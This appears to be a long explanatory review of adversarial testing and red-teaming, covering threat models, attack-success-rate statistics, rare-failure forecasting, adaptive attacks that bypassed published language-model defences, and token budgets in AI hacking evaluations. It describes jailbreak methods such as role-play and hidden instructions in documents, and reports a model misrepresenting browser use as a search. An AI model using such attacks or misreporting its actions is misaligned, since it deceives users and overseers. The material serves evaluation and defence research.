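# The costs and limits of adversarial testing: assumed adversaries, infrastructure and system wear

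## What is adversarial testing, and what are its three main trade-offs?

Adversarial testing means attacking a system, with permission from whoever is responsible for it, to find out how it fails. The system under test may be a drone, a company's computer network, a chatbot or anything else an enemy might want to break. Testers may attack it directly or only make its surroundings hostile, for instance by jamming the radio link that a drone depends on. They call the people or programs that play the enemy a red team. The practice began in the military and spread to computer security and then to AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that what began as an exercise in critical thinking has narrowed, for generative AI, to mostly a search for flaws in single models.

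The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes three drawbacks of attacking one's own system to test it: the enemy in the test may not behave like the real one, the facilities and staff are expensive, and repeated attacks wear the system out.

### Ordinary tests, benchmarks and proofs

The Department of Defense defines ordinary test and evaluation as comparing a system or its parts with requirements and specifications. If a drone has to fly forty kilometres with a given load, the tester flies it that far with that load. An adversarial tester starts by imagining someone who wants to bring the drone down and has no reason to stick to the conditions in the requirements.

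Adversarial testing can find failures that are too rare for random testing to catch. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning models against attack, consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. The chance that a million random trials turn up at least one failure is $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}$, or just under 0.1%. An attacker searches for the bad input instead of waiting for it. If a powerful attacker searches and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that chance won't trigger a failure either, so the method is useful even for a system nobody will attack. The attacker's strength matters a great deal, though. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because other researchers had quickly broken most published defences, whose inventors had tested them badly.

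A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 resources for AI red-teaming. At one end of the range were benchmarking tools such as Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA. These are convenient, run many tests at once and may calculate an attack success rate, which here means the share of tests the system failed. But a benchmark sends the same stored prompts whatever the system answers, whereas a human attacker can follow up an answer that hints at a weakness. At the other end were frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, for which the red team has to supply its own test data and code. These suit adversarial testing better but take more work.

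Formal verification tries to replace sampling with proof. Engineers write down a property that the system must have, then show mathematically that the design has it in every possible state. Adversarial testing still relies on sampling, though testers choose the samples deliberately, so it can prove that a flaw exists but not that the system has none. The Department of Defense notes that formal verification needs costly experts, takes a lot of computation for large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. Testers cannot make up for these limits by trying everything, so someone has to choose which attacks to try. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, on a companion guidebook for AI-enabled systems, "Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components".

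### The threat model

That choice is the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. With a malware detector, for example, the attacker's goal is to get a malicious program past the detector, and making a harmless program set off the alarm may be of no interest. The attacker can rewrite the malicious program in any way that leaves it able to do its damage. The attacker's knowledge may range from the detector's verdicts alone (a black-box attack) to its full design and every internal parameter (a white-box attack). Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, an old rule in cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle, though the defender may keep a small replaceable secret such as a key.

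An adversarial test needs limits on the attacker, even though they can seem to favour the defender unfairly. An attacker with no limits could alter the model's memory, so every system would fail and the test would mean little. If a developer claims that a system is "secure" without saying against whom, no experiment can contradict the claim.

CSET uses a bank vault to show how the threat model affects the result. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team rope and lockpicks. If the bank is instead worried about a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it gives the team personnel files, because lockpicks would only make the smooth talker look suspicious. If the bank equips its team for the wrong threat, the team fails to open the vault and the bank is falsely reassured, because the test didn't cover the threat it actually faces.

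### One network, attacked in two ways

Red teams choose the assumed adversary in two broad ways. In adversary emulation, the team copies the known methods of particular real attackers. In worst-case testing, it looks for the most damaging attack possible within stated limits, whoever might carry it out.

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-documented case of emulation at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. In 2010, MITRE set up a research environment called FMX on a live part of its own company network. One team periodically imitated known intrusion groups there, and a second team searched the monitoring data for traces. The exercises assumed that the attacker had already got in. MITRE judged success by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To make the imitation accurate, the researchers catalogued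 what real groups had done. That catalogue became ATT&CK, which MITRE released to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques. Security teams now use it to plan emulations.

A different team, given a worst-case brief for the same network, would start from a set of permissions instead of the catalogue. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes generous permissions for testing AI companies' defences against the most capable states: an insider's credentials, network access that stands in for an undiscovered software flaw, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system. Within those limits, the team would look for whatever does the most harm.

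The two tests could easily produce different findings. Emulation might show that the alarms miss a known group's usual way of moving between machines, which the defenders can act on the same week. The worst-case team might find a route that no group has ever used, and an attacker might use it next year or nobody might ever bother with it. Emulation also leaves a gap because, as Strom and colleagues point out, an attacker can carry out one catalogued technique by many procedures. A defender who watches for one Windows command that reveals network settings will miss an intruder who gets the same details with another command.

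For machine-learning models, the worst case has an exact form. Carlini and colleagues define it as an average of worst cases, which for a test on $n$ inputs comes to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{z\,:\,d(z,x_i)<\epsilon} L(y_i, f(z))$$

The attacker can replace an ordinary input $x_i$, whose correct answer is $y_i$, with any $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of it. The test records the largest error $L$ that the model $f$ makes on any such $z$, then averages these errors over the inputs. $L$ represents the attacker's goal, while the distance measure $d$ and the limit $\epsilon$ represent the attacker's capability. Testers usually can't compute the "max" exactly, so they run the best attacks they have and report the worst result they find, though the true worst case may be worse. Without the "max", this would be an average-case test, and a few hundred or a few thousand samples would be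 enough.

Sources define "red team" differently, so two organisations can both report that a red team attacked their network and mean quite different tests. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a red team as a group authorised to emulate "a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Strom and colleagues reserve "red teaming" for exercises that use no intelligence about known attackers, which distinguishes it from emulation.

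### What the Pentagon guidebook contains

The Department of Defense published its guidebook in September 2025, mainly for the government teams that test military machines able to act without continuous human control. Its guidance is not binding. Section 5.3.5 covers adversarial testing in less than three of the guidebook's roughly two hundred pages.

The section describes a method in which simulated enemy forces and hostile AI programs probe the system for weak points, and analysts then work out what a successful attack would do to the mission. The second part has a long history at the Pentagon. A memo from its operational test office, DOT&E (2014), defined an adversarial assessment as a test of whether a unit could support its missions under "validated and representative cyber threat activity". Testers should repeat the attacks in cycles, vary them as they learn about the system, and check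 each layer of defence against several types of attack.

In return, the Department of Defense expects systems to hold up better in contested surroundings and engineers to find and fix vulnerabilities before an enemy uses them. It also lists better estimates of mission risk "against a full spectrum of threats", early notice of necessary upgrades, and information about likely enemy tactics that helps mission planners. This last benefit is somewhat doubtful, because a scripted enemy can reveal only the tactics its designers gave it. A hostile program that searches for its own tactics may find new ones, but a real enemy might not choose them.

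Adversarial testing has three main trade-offs. Assumptions about the adversary "may not fully represent real-world threats", which makes the test less effective. Designing, managing and maintaining the adversarial tools requires spending money on infrastructure and personnel. Repeated attacks may increase wear and stress on the system, so the programme may need additional systems to test.

The section gives no figures for any of the three trade-offs. A programme manager reading it would not learn what a red team costs, how fast testing wears out a system, or how often the assumed adversary turns out to be wrong. The only further reading is a 2018 paper by Tuncali and colleagues on generating tests for self-driving cars in simulation, which puts no wear on physical cars. Other chapters add, also without numbers, that test ranges date from an era of older systems, many tools serve only the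 project that built them, and people who know testing often don't know autonomy, or the reverse.

### Why saving on one trade-off worsens another

In a real programme, the three trade-offs compete for the same budget. For example, the wear described in the last bullet adds the cost of a new drone when the old one wears out.

A test might start with an enemy that only sends false data to a drone. To make the enemy more realistic, the testers have it also jam the drone's radio and change tactics when the drone adapts. They now need transmitters, a range where they are allowed to transmit, operators who understand electronic warfare, and more flights to cover the new combinations. Each flight adds wear to the airframe. If money runs short, the manager will cut range days or operators, and the enemy will go back to a short script, even if nobody chose to portray a weaker adversary.

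*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2025, provides evidence for the pattern. Range safety, security, cost and logistics all constrain live tests, and the office asks for more aircraft and targets that can pass for enemy ones and for more trained cyber red teams. Recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two simulated threats that were validated by the intelligence agencies and available for operational tests. The unmanned ship on which the Navy has traditionally tested close-in defence against anti-ship missiles is nearing the end of its service life and needs replacing, though DOT&E does not say how much the tests have aged it. The office's duties include commenting on test resources, so one would expect it to list shortages, but the count of only two validated threats is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

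Time limits adversarial testing, as money does. The Pentagon manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) requires testers to combine cooperative and adversarial tactics and to use current threat intelligence. It also tells them to plan the adversarial part collaboratively, because testing periods are limited.

Gekker and colleagues see the same problem outside the military, where organisations frequently give red teams too few resources or forbid certain kinds of attack, and come away with a false sense of security. Several of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. This is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for bigger exercises, but it doesn't make it less plausible that limited tests create false confidence.

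A more realistic test does not always cost more. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of red-teaming in AI and in computer security, criticises AI red teams for concentrating on the model and ignoring easier paths to the same end. For example, an attacker who wants a company's data may be able to use a stolen password instead of a clever prompt. Testing for that could be both more realistic and cheaper, and a red team that overlooks it lacks a good threat model.

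### A drone, a company network and a language model

The guidebook covers machines that act physically, and the trade-offs apply most literally to drones. Adversarial test flights wear out parts and can end in a crash, and the test range needs airspace and safety staff. Simulation and cheaper stand-in aircraft can replace some of these flights, but they make the tests somewhat less realistic.

An intrusion on a company network puts the business at risk but does almost nothing to the hardware. That risk is probably one reason owners restrict what a red team may do. Skilled people are a large part of the cost. Catalogues such as ATT&CK make it fairly easy to imitate known groups, but according to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial service can fully simulate a highly resourced state.

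Attacks on a language model take little effort to run, and the main difficulty is judging the results. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) explains that an automated red team typically needs one model to write the attacks, the target model to answer them, and another model to judge the answers. The judge can be wrong. Over half of the evaluation tools that CSET examined used AI scorers, and CSET found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the scores were. Testing doesn't wear down a language model as it does a drone, because answering a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The problem of the assumed adversary remains, because a program can send a million prompts without anyone having considered who would attack the model or why.

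## What does a test result show about attackers who were not tested?

An attack success rate is an average over the attacks that a red team chose to run. Let $s(a)$ be the chance that one attempt with attack type $a$ succeeds, and let $q(a)$ be the share of the red team's attempts that use this type. Given enough attempts, the measured rate settles close to

$$T=\sum_a q(a)\,s(a)$$

Real attackers choose a mix of their own, $p(a)$, and succeed at the rate

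$$R=\sum_a p(a)\,s(a)$$

The two rates agree if the mixes are the same or if every type of attack works equally well. Otherwise, $T$ describes the red team's attacks and may be a poor guide to anyone else's.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a published success rate for an AI model as an estimate of a quantity that depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and what resources they may use. Researchers often leave that quantity undefined. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts on political activity, only one asked for something that would clearly breach OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions gets a higher attack success rate without having done anything wrong.

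### An example with three types of attack

Suppose a company red-teams an AI assistant that reads its staff's documents. Attackers can ask directly for something forbidden, ask the assistant to play a character who has no rules, or hide instructions in a document that the assistant will read. The red team doesn't think of hidden instructions. With invented numbers, the situation might be:

| Attack type | Chance of success, $s$ | Share of test, $q$ | Share of real attacks, $p$ |
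|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2% | 80% | 50% |
| Role-play | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hidden instructions | 60% | 0% | 20% |

The red team measures a success rate of $0.8\times0.02+0.2\times0.10$, or 3.6%. Real attackers succeed at a rate of $0.5\times0.02+0.3\times0.10+0.2\times0.60$, or 16%. In the worst case, an attacker uses only hidden instructions and succeeds 60% of the time. The red team measured correctly, and a longer test would only have made its 3.6% estimate more precise.

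The gap between $T$ and $R$ has a limit, which is the total variation distance between the two mixes:

$$|R-T|\;\le\;\frac12\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|$$

The total variation distance is the smallest share of attempts that would have to change type for the test's mix to match the real one. Changing an attempt's type can change its chance of success by at most 1, from certain failure to certain success, so the overall success rate can't change by more than that share. In the example, 30% of attempts move away from direct requests, 10 points to role-play and 20 to hidden instructions, so the limit is 30 points. The actual gap is 12.4 points. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) derives a similar bound for a classifier's error rate when the share of positive cases is uncertain. That bound is twice as wide because it counts both the share that leaves one group and the share that arrives in the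 other.

If the company later learns what real attackers do, it can correct part of the mismatch without new tests. It weights each tested attempt by $p(a)/q(a)$, which is 0.625 for direct requests and 1.5 for role-play. Together, these two types contribute 4 percentage points to the real success rate. Hidden instructions were not tested, so their weight would be 0.2 divided by zero, and there are no results to weight. They make up a fifth of real attacks and could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the real rate lies between 4% and 24%.

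*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states the general condition that reweighting needs a sample with some coverage of everything that occurs in the target population, and adds that thin coverage makes the estimates very noisy. If the red team had made 1,000 attempts and only one used hidden instructions, that attempt would have a weight of 200. The corrected estimate would be about 4% if that attempt failed and about 24% if it succeeded.

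But the company will rarely know $p$, and $p$ changes. Attackers copy whatever works, which pushes the real rate towards the worst case. Worst-case testing doesn't require knowing $p$, but the testers still have to think of the attack. This red team would have reported role-play's 10% as the worst case.

Red teams probably leave out far more than one type. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues broke eight well-known attacks on machine-learning models into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. They approximated the worst case by taking the best result that any of the attacks achieved at each level of effort. The attacks that came closest to this worst case varied greatly with the data, the threat model and whether the developers had trained the model to resist attack. A red team that runs only the usual handful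 therefore has $q(a)=0$ for almost all of the 576, and can't assume that its handful includes the strongest attack on its own system.

Even within a type that the red team tested, the success rate can vary a lot with wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in eight million. For the most dangerous rewording, the chance was 28%. So $s(a)$ is an average over wordings, and real attackers may word their requests differently from the red team.

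Finally, the tester relies on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. If the judge recognises a share $t$ of true successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the measured rate is $tT+f(1-T)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on them. False alarms distort the measured rate more when successes are rare. A judge that catches 90% of successes and flags 5% of failures would turn the company's 3.6% into 8.1%.

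### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with chance $r$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with chance $1-(1-r)^k$. At 3.6% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 52%.

This assumes that the attacker picks a type afresh each time from the test's mix. If each attacker chooses one type and keeps to it, we have to average over attackers instead:

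$$\sum_a q(a)\left[1-(1-s(a))^{20}\right]\approx 0.8\times0.33+0.2\times0.88\approx 44\%$$

The figure is lower because most attackers use all 20 attempts on direct requests, which rarely work. For a given average chance of success per attempt, fewer attackers eventually succeed when that chance varies more between them. With the real mix, the same calculation gives 97% for attackers who choose a method anew for each attempt and 63% for those who keep the same one. A defender can lower all these figures by blocking an account after a few suspicious requests.

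Published success rates can differ widely just because researchers counted attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison on Meta's Llama 2 model in which an attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and another, GCG, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 answers per prompt and picked the most promising, while GCG sampled one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

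They then ran a version of the experiment themselves, with 100 prompts and 49 answers per prompt at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% at nearly all settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for others, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

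Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this unevenness to make forecasts. They give each harmful request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ attempts, then for a larger number $N$

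$$A_N\approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts that 80% will succeed within 1,000. Treating all requests as equally easy would give 99.9%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They warn that the fit is specific to the requests used and may change with a different set. They also found that a single attempt can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

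None of these calculations allows for learning. An attacker who notices that direct requests keep failing can switch methods. Splitting the 20 attempts evenly between direct requests and role-play gives a 72% chance of success, and using role-play throughout gives 88%. An attacker who thinks of using hidden instructions has a 94% chance of success within three attempts. Attackers can also learn from failures, for example if the wording of a refusal hints at which rule the request triggered. If the chance of success starts at 3.6% and grows by a tenth of its value after each failure, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds about 89% of the time, instead of 52%.

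### When no attack succeeds

If the true success rate for a red team's mix is $T$, the probability that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-T)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $T$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on $T$ is about 1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and limits it to samples of more than 30.

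The bound on $T$ applies only to the tested mix. Suppose the company fixes its assistant so that direct requests and role-play never work, but hidden instructions still succeed 60% of the time. The red team could make a million attempts without success and put the rate below three in a million, even though real attackers would succeed 12% of the time.

Testing every type of attack at least a little helps, but the bound then depends on the type covered least. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) studies this problem for protection systems, where the mix of demands in testing can differ from the mix in use. For independent attempts, a simple cautious bound multiplies $3/n$ by the largest value of $p(a)/q(a)$. This assumes the worst case, in which all of the system's weakness lies in the type that the red team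 tested least relative to its real share. If hidden instructions make up 1% of the test and 20% of real attacks, the ratio is 20, so 3,000 clean attempts support a bound of about 2% rather than the 0.1% from the plain rule.

The rule of three also doesn't suit good red teams, which change their approach after each failure. Their attempts don't come from a fixed mix, so $3/n$ no longer bounds any well-defined rate. Such a team's failure to break a defence is still evidence, and Carlini and colleagues trust it more than the failure of standard attacks, because researchers developed and tuned those attacks against older defences.

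*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding an input that makes a model fail does not establish how often the model fails.

### Forecasting rare failures

By the rule of three, bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes three million attempts without a failure. People send AI models billions of requests a day, so even failures that rare will happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict such rare failures from small tests. For each query, they measured the chance that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording whether one answer did. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries looks safe in an ordinary test, but its chance of getting one is above zero and can be compared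 with that of other queries.

They then looked at how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries. Let $h_n$ be the chance for roughly the most dangerous query in $n$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that $-\ln h_n$ often shrinks as a power of $n$. Plotted against $n$ on logarithmic axes, it then follows a straight line. The researchers fitted this line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extended it. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a chance of $10^{-6}$ and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the chance will be about 0.2% for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the most dangerous of 100,000.

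In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

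For most of this work, the researchers measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the chance of any harmful answer, because it takes less computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated harm. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

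Jones and colleagues forecast results for a larger number of queries, but they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution ($p=q$ in the notation above) and that attackers do not adapt. They acknowledge that real attackers may well adapt. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would be a much larger extrapolation.

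Later work has made the individual chances easier to measure. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. To measure such risks without so much sampling, they altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. This applies the company's reweighting method to outputs, with the same condition that the altered model must be able to produce every answer the original could. They met this condition by mixing some of the original model back in. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the highest risk in the remaining 70%, with good results. However, they split the questions at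 random, so versions of the same question could end up on both sides, making the test easier than one with new questions.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion by changing the model's weights. On GPT-2 Small, they used 128 samples per estimate for events rarer than one in ten million. On average across these events, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The models were small by current standards. The input also stayed fixed, so the result covers rare events that occur by chance with a known prompt, but not new prompts an attacker might write.

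In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead tried to bring $q$ closer to $p$. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had the new model write a replacement. They compared forecasts from these replayed conversations with forecasts from prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least half after a release, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and the selected prompts 54%, little better than chance. But for GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations were not clearly more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

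The largest error for GPT-5.4 was twenty-onefold. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, and the real rate was 35.2. The mix of conversations was not the main cause. The simulated environment differed from the real one, which breaks an assumption behind the formulas for $T$ and $R$, namely that $s(a)$ is the same in the test and in the field. If the chance in the field is $s'(a)$, the gap has two parts:

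$$\sum_a (p(a)-q(a))\,s(a)\;+\;\sum_a p(a)\,(s'(a)-s(a))$$

Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They estimated that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predictions from replayed conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases, but the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming for those. The replayed conversations also contain only the attacks that people tried on the older model, so they don't include attacks invented after the release.

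## What happens when the assumed adversary is weaker than the real one?

If real attackers tend to use more effective methods than the red team, the measured attack success rate will be too low. A red team's adversary may be too weak because the team runs a fixed list of attacks while real attackers adapt, cuts off an attacker who would have succeeded with more time, or relies on a program that finds one trick and repeats it. The best evidence comes from tests of AI systems, because researchers can cheaply rerun the same test with a stronger attacker.

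### Fixed attacks against attackers who adapt

An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Many attack programs find such a change using the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each pixel to increase the classifier's error. They take a small step in that direction, recalculate the gradient and repeat. This is a common way to approximate the "max" in the worst-case formula.

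A defence can defeat this procedure without making the classifier much harder to fool. For example, it might round each pixel's brightness to the nearest of ten levels before classification. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attack program stops where it started. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate which way to change the pixels as if the rounding weren't there.

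In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, though none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to standard attacks. Athalye and colleagues identified three types of these gradients and developed a technique for getting around each.

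They also described behaviours that reveal such a defence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers then began to treat five warning signs as a sufficient test, so a defence that showed none of them passed. But some defences with useless gradients don't show the signs, so a weak defence could pass this fixed test too.

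The same pattern appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

Many researchers test such defences with stored prompts from earlier work, which worked against an older model when they were published. A defence that did nothing but recognise 500 published prompts would have an attack success rate of 0% on a test made of those prompts, but an attacker who wrote a new one would get through as easily as if the defence weren't there. Real defences generalise at least somewhat beyond the examples their developers used, but a fixed test can't measure how far.

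Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The 90% figure therefore does not predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters that block unsophisticated attackers. A developer who claims that a defence does more than this needs to test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

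One way to get such attackers is to hold a public competition. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, worked with the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers on a paper about a large public competition to develop new attacks on AI agents.

### Attackers who stop too early

Adapting takes time, and testers usually set a limit. For an AI agent, the limit is often a token budget, a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the agent may process in one run. AISI gives agents hacking tasks to find out what an attacker with the same model could do, so the cap is an assumption about how much the attacker can spend. If an agent runs out of tokens, AISI records a failure, even though a criminal gang or a government could have paid for it to continue.

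The assumption used to be fairly harmless, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens helped little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. AISI and the red-teaming company Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than usual. When an agent's record of its work grew too long for the model to read at once, a tool condensed it.

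Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, and rose more for the newer models. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget $B$ added roughly the same number of percentage points, $c$, to the success rate $S$:

$$S(B)\approx S(B_0)+c\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so $c$ is about 5.4 percentage points, and reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens. The formula must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and AISI warns that its samples were too small to determine the true rates precisely.

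An attacker could easily afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's earlier standard was 2.5 million tokens. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, a test with that cap simulates an attacker who gives up after spending less than $3.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. The cost per success is very high when the cap on each run's budget is so low that hardly any run succeeds, and a very high cap lets agents waste tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. On difficult tasks, both organisations found that the cost per success fell and then rose again as the budget grew. An attacker who wants value for money would stop near the budget where that cost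 is lowest, so a tester who stops well before that point is assuming an attacker who budgets poorly.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 worked on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. The researchers added data from earlier AISI hacking tests, in which ten models attempted 71 short tasks with up to 50 million tokens and five attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, with up to 100 million. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions.

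The benefit of a larger budget varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
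| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The usual budget for the two software benchmarks was already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether a break-in method succeeds.

AISI also helped agents in the hacking tests by telling them when they had completed a task. On Humanity's Last Exam, telling models whether each answer was right raised the average gain from 8.3 points to 15.5. This help seems fair in the hacking tests, since a real intruder can usually see whether the intrusion worked.

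All ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks when they reached the cap, according to McFadyen and colleagues, who measured the slope at the end of each curve:

$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here $y(B)$ is the success rate at the cap and $y(B/2)$ the rate at half the cap, so $g$ is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth counted as weak if $g$ was below 1. That threshold is low, because with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two more successes among the 355 attempts between half the cap and the cap are enough to exceed it. The finding that every curve was still rising is therefore weak evidence of how much higher the curves would go.

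AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) gives a better estimate of the size of the effect, using a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million moved the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The tokens a task needs grow roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

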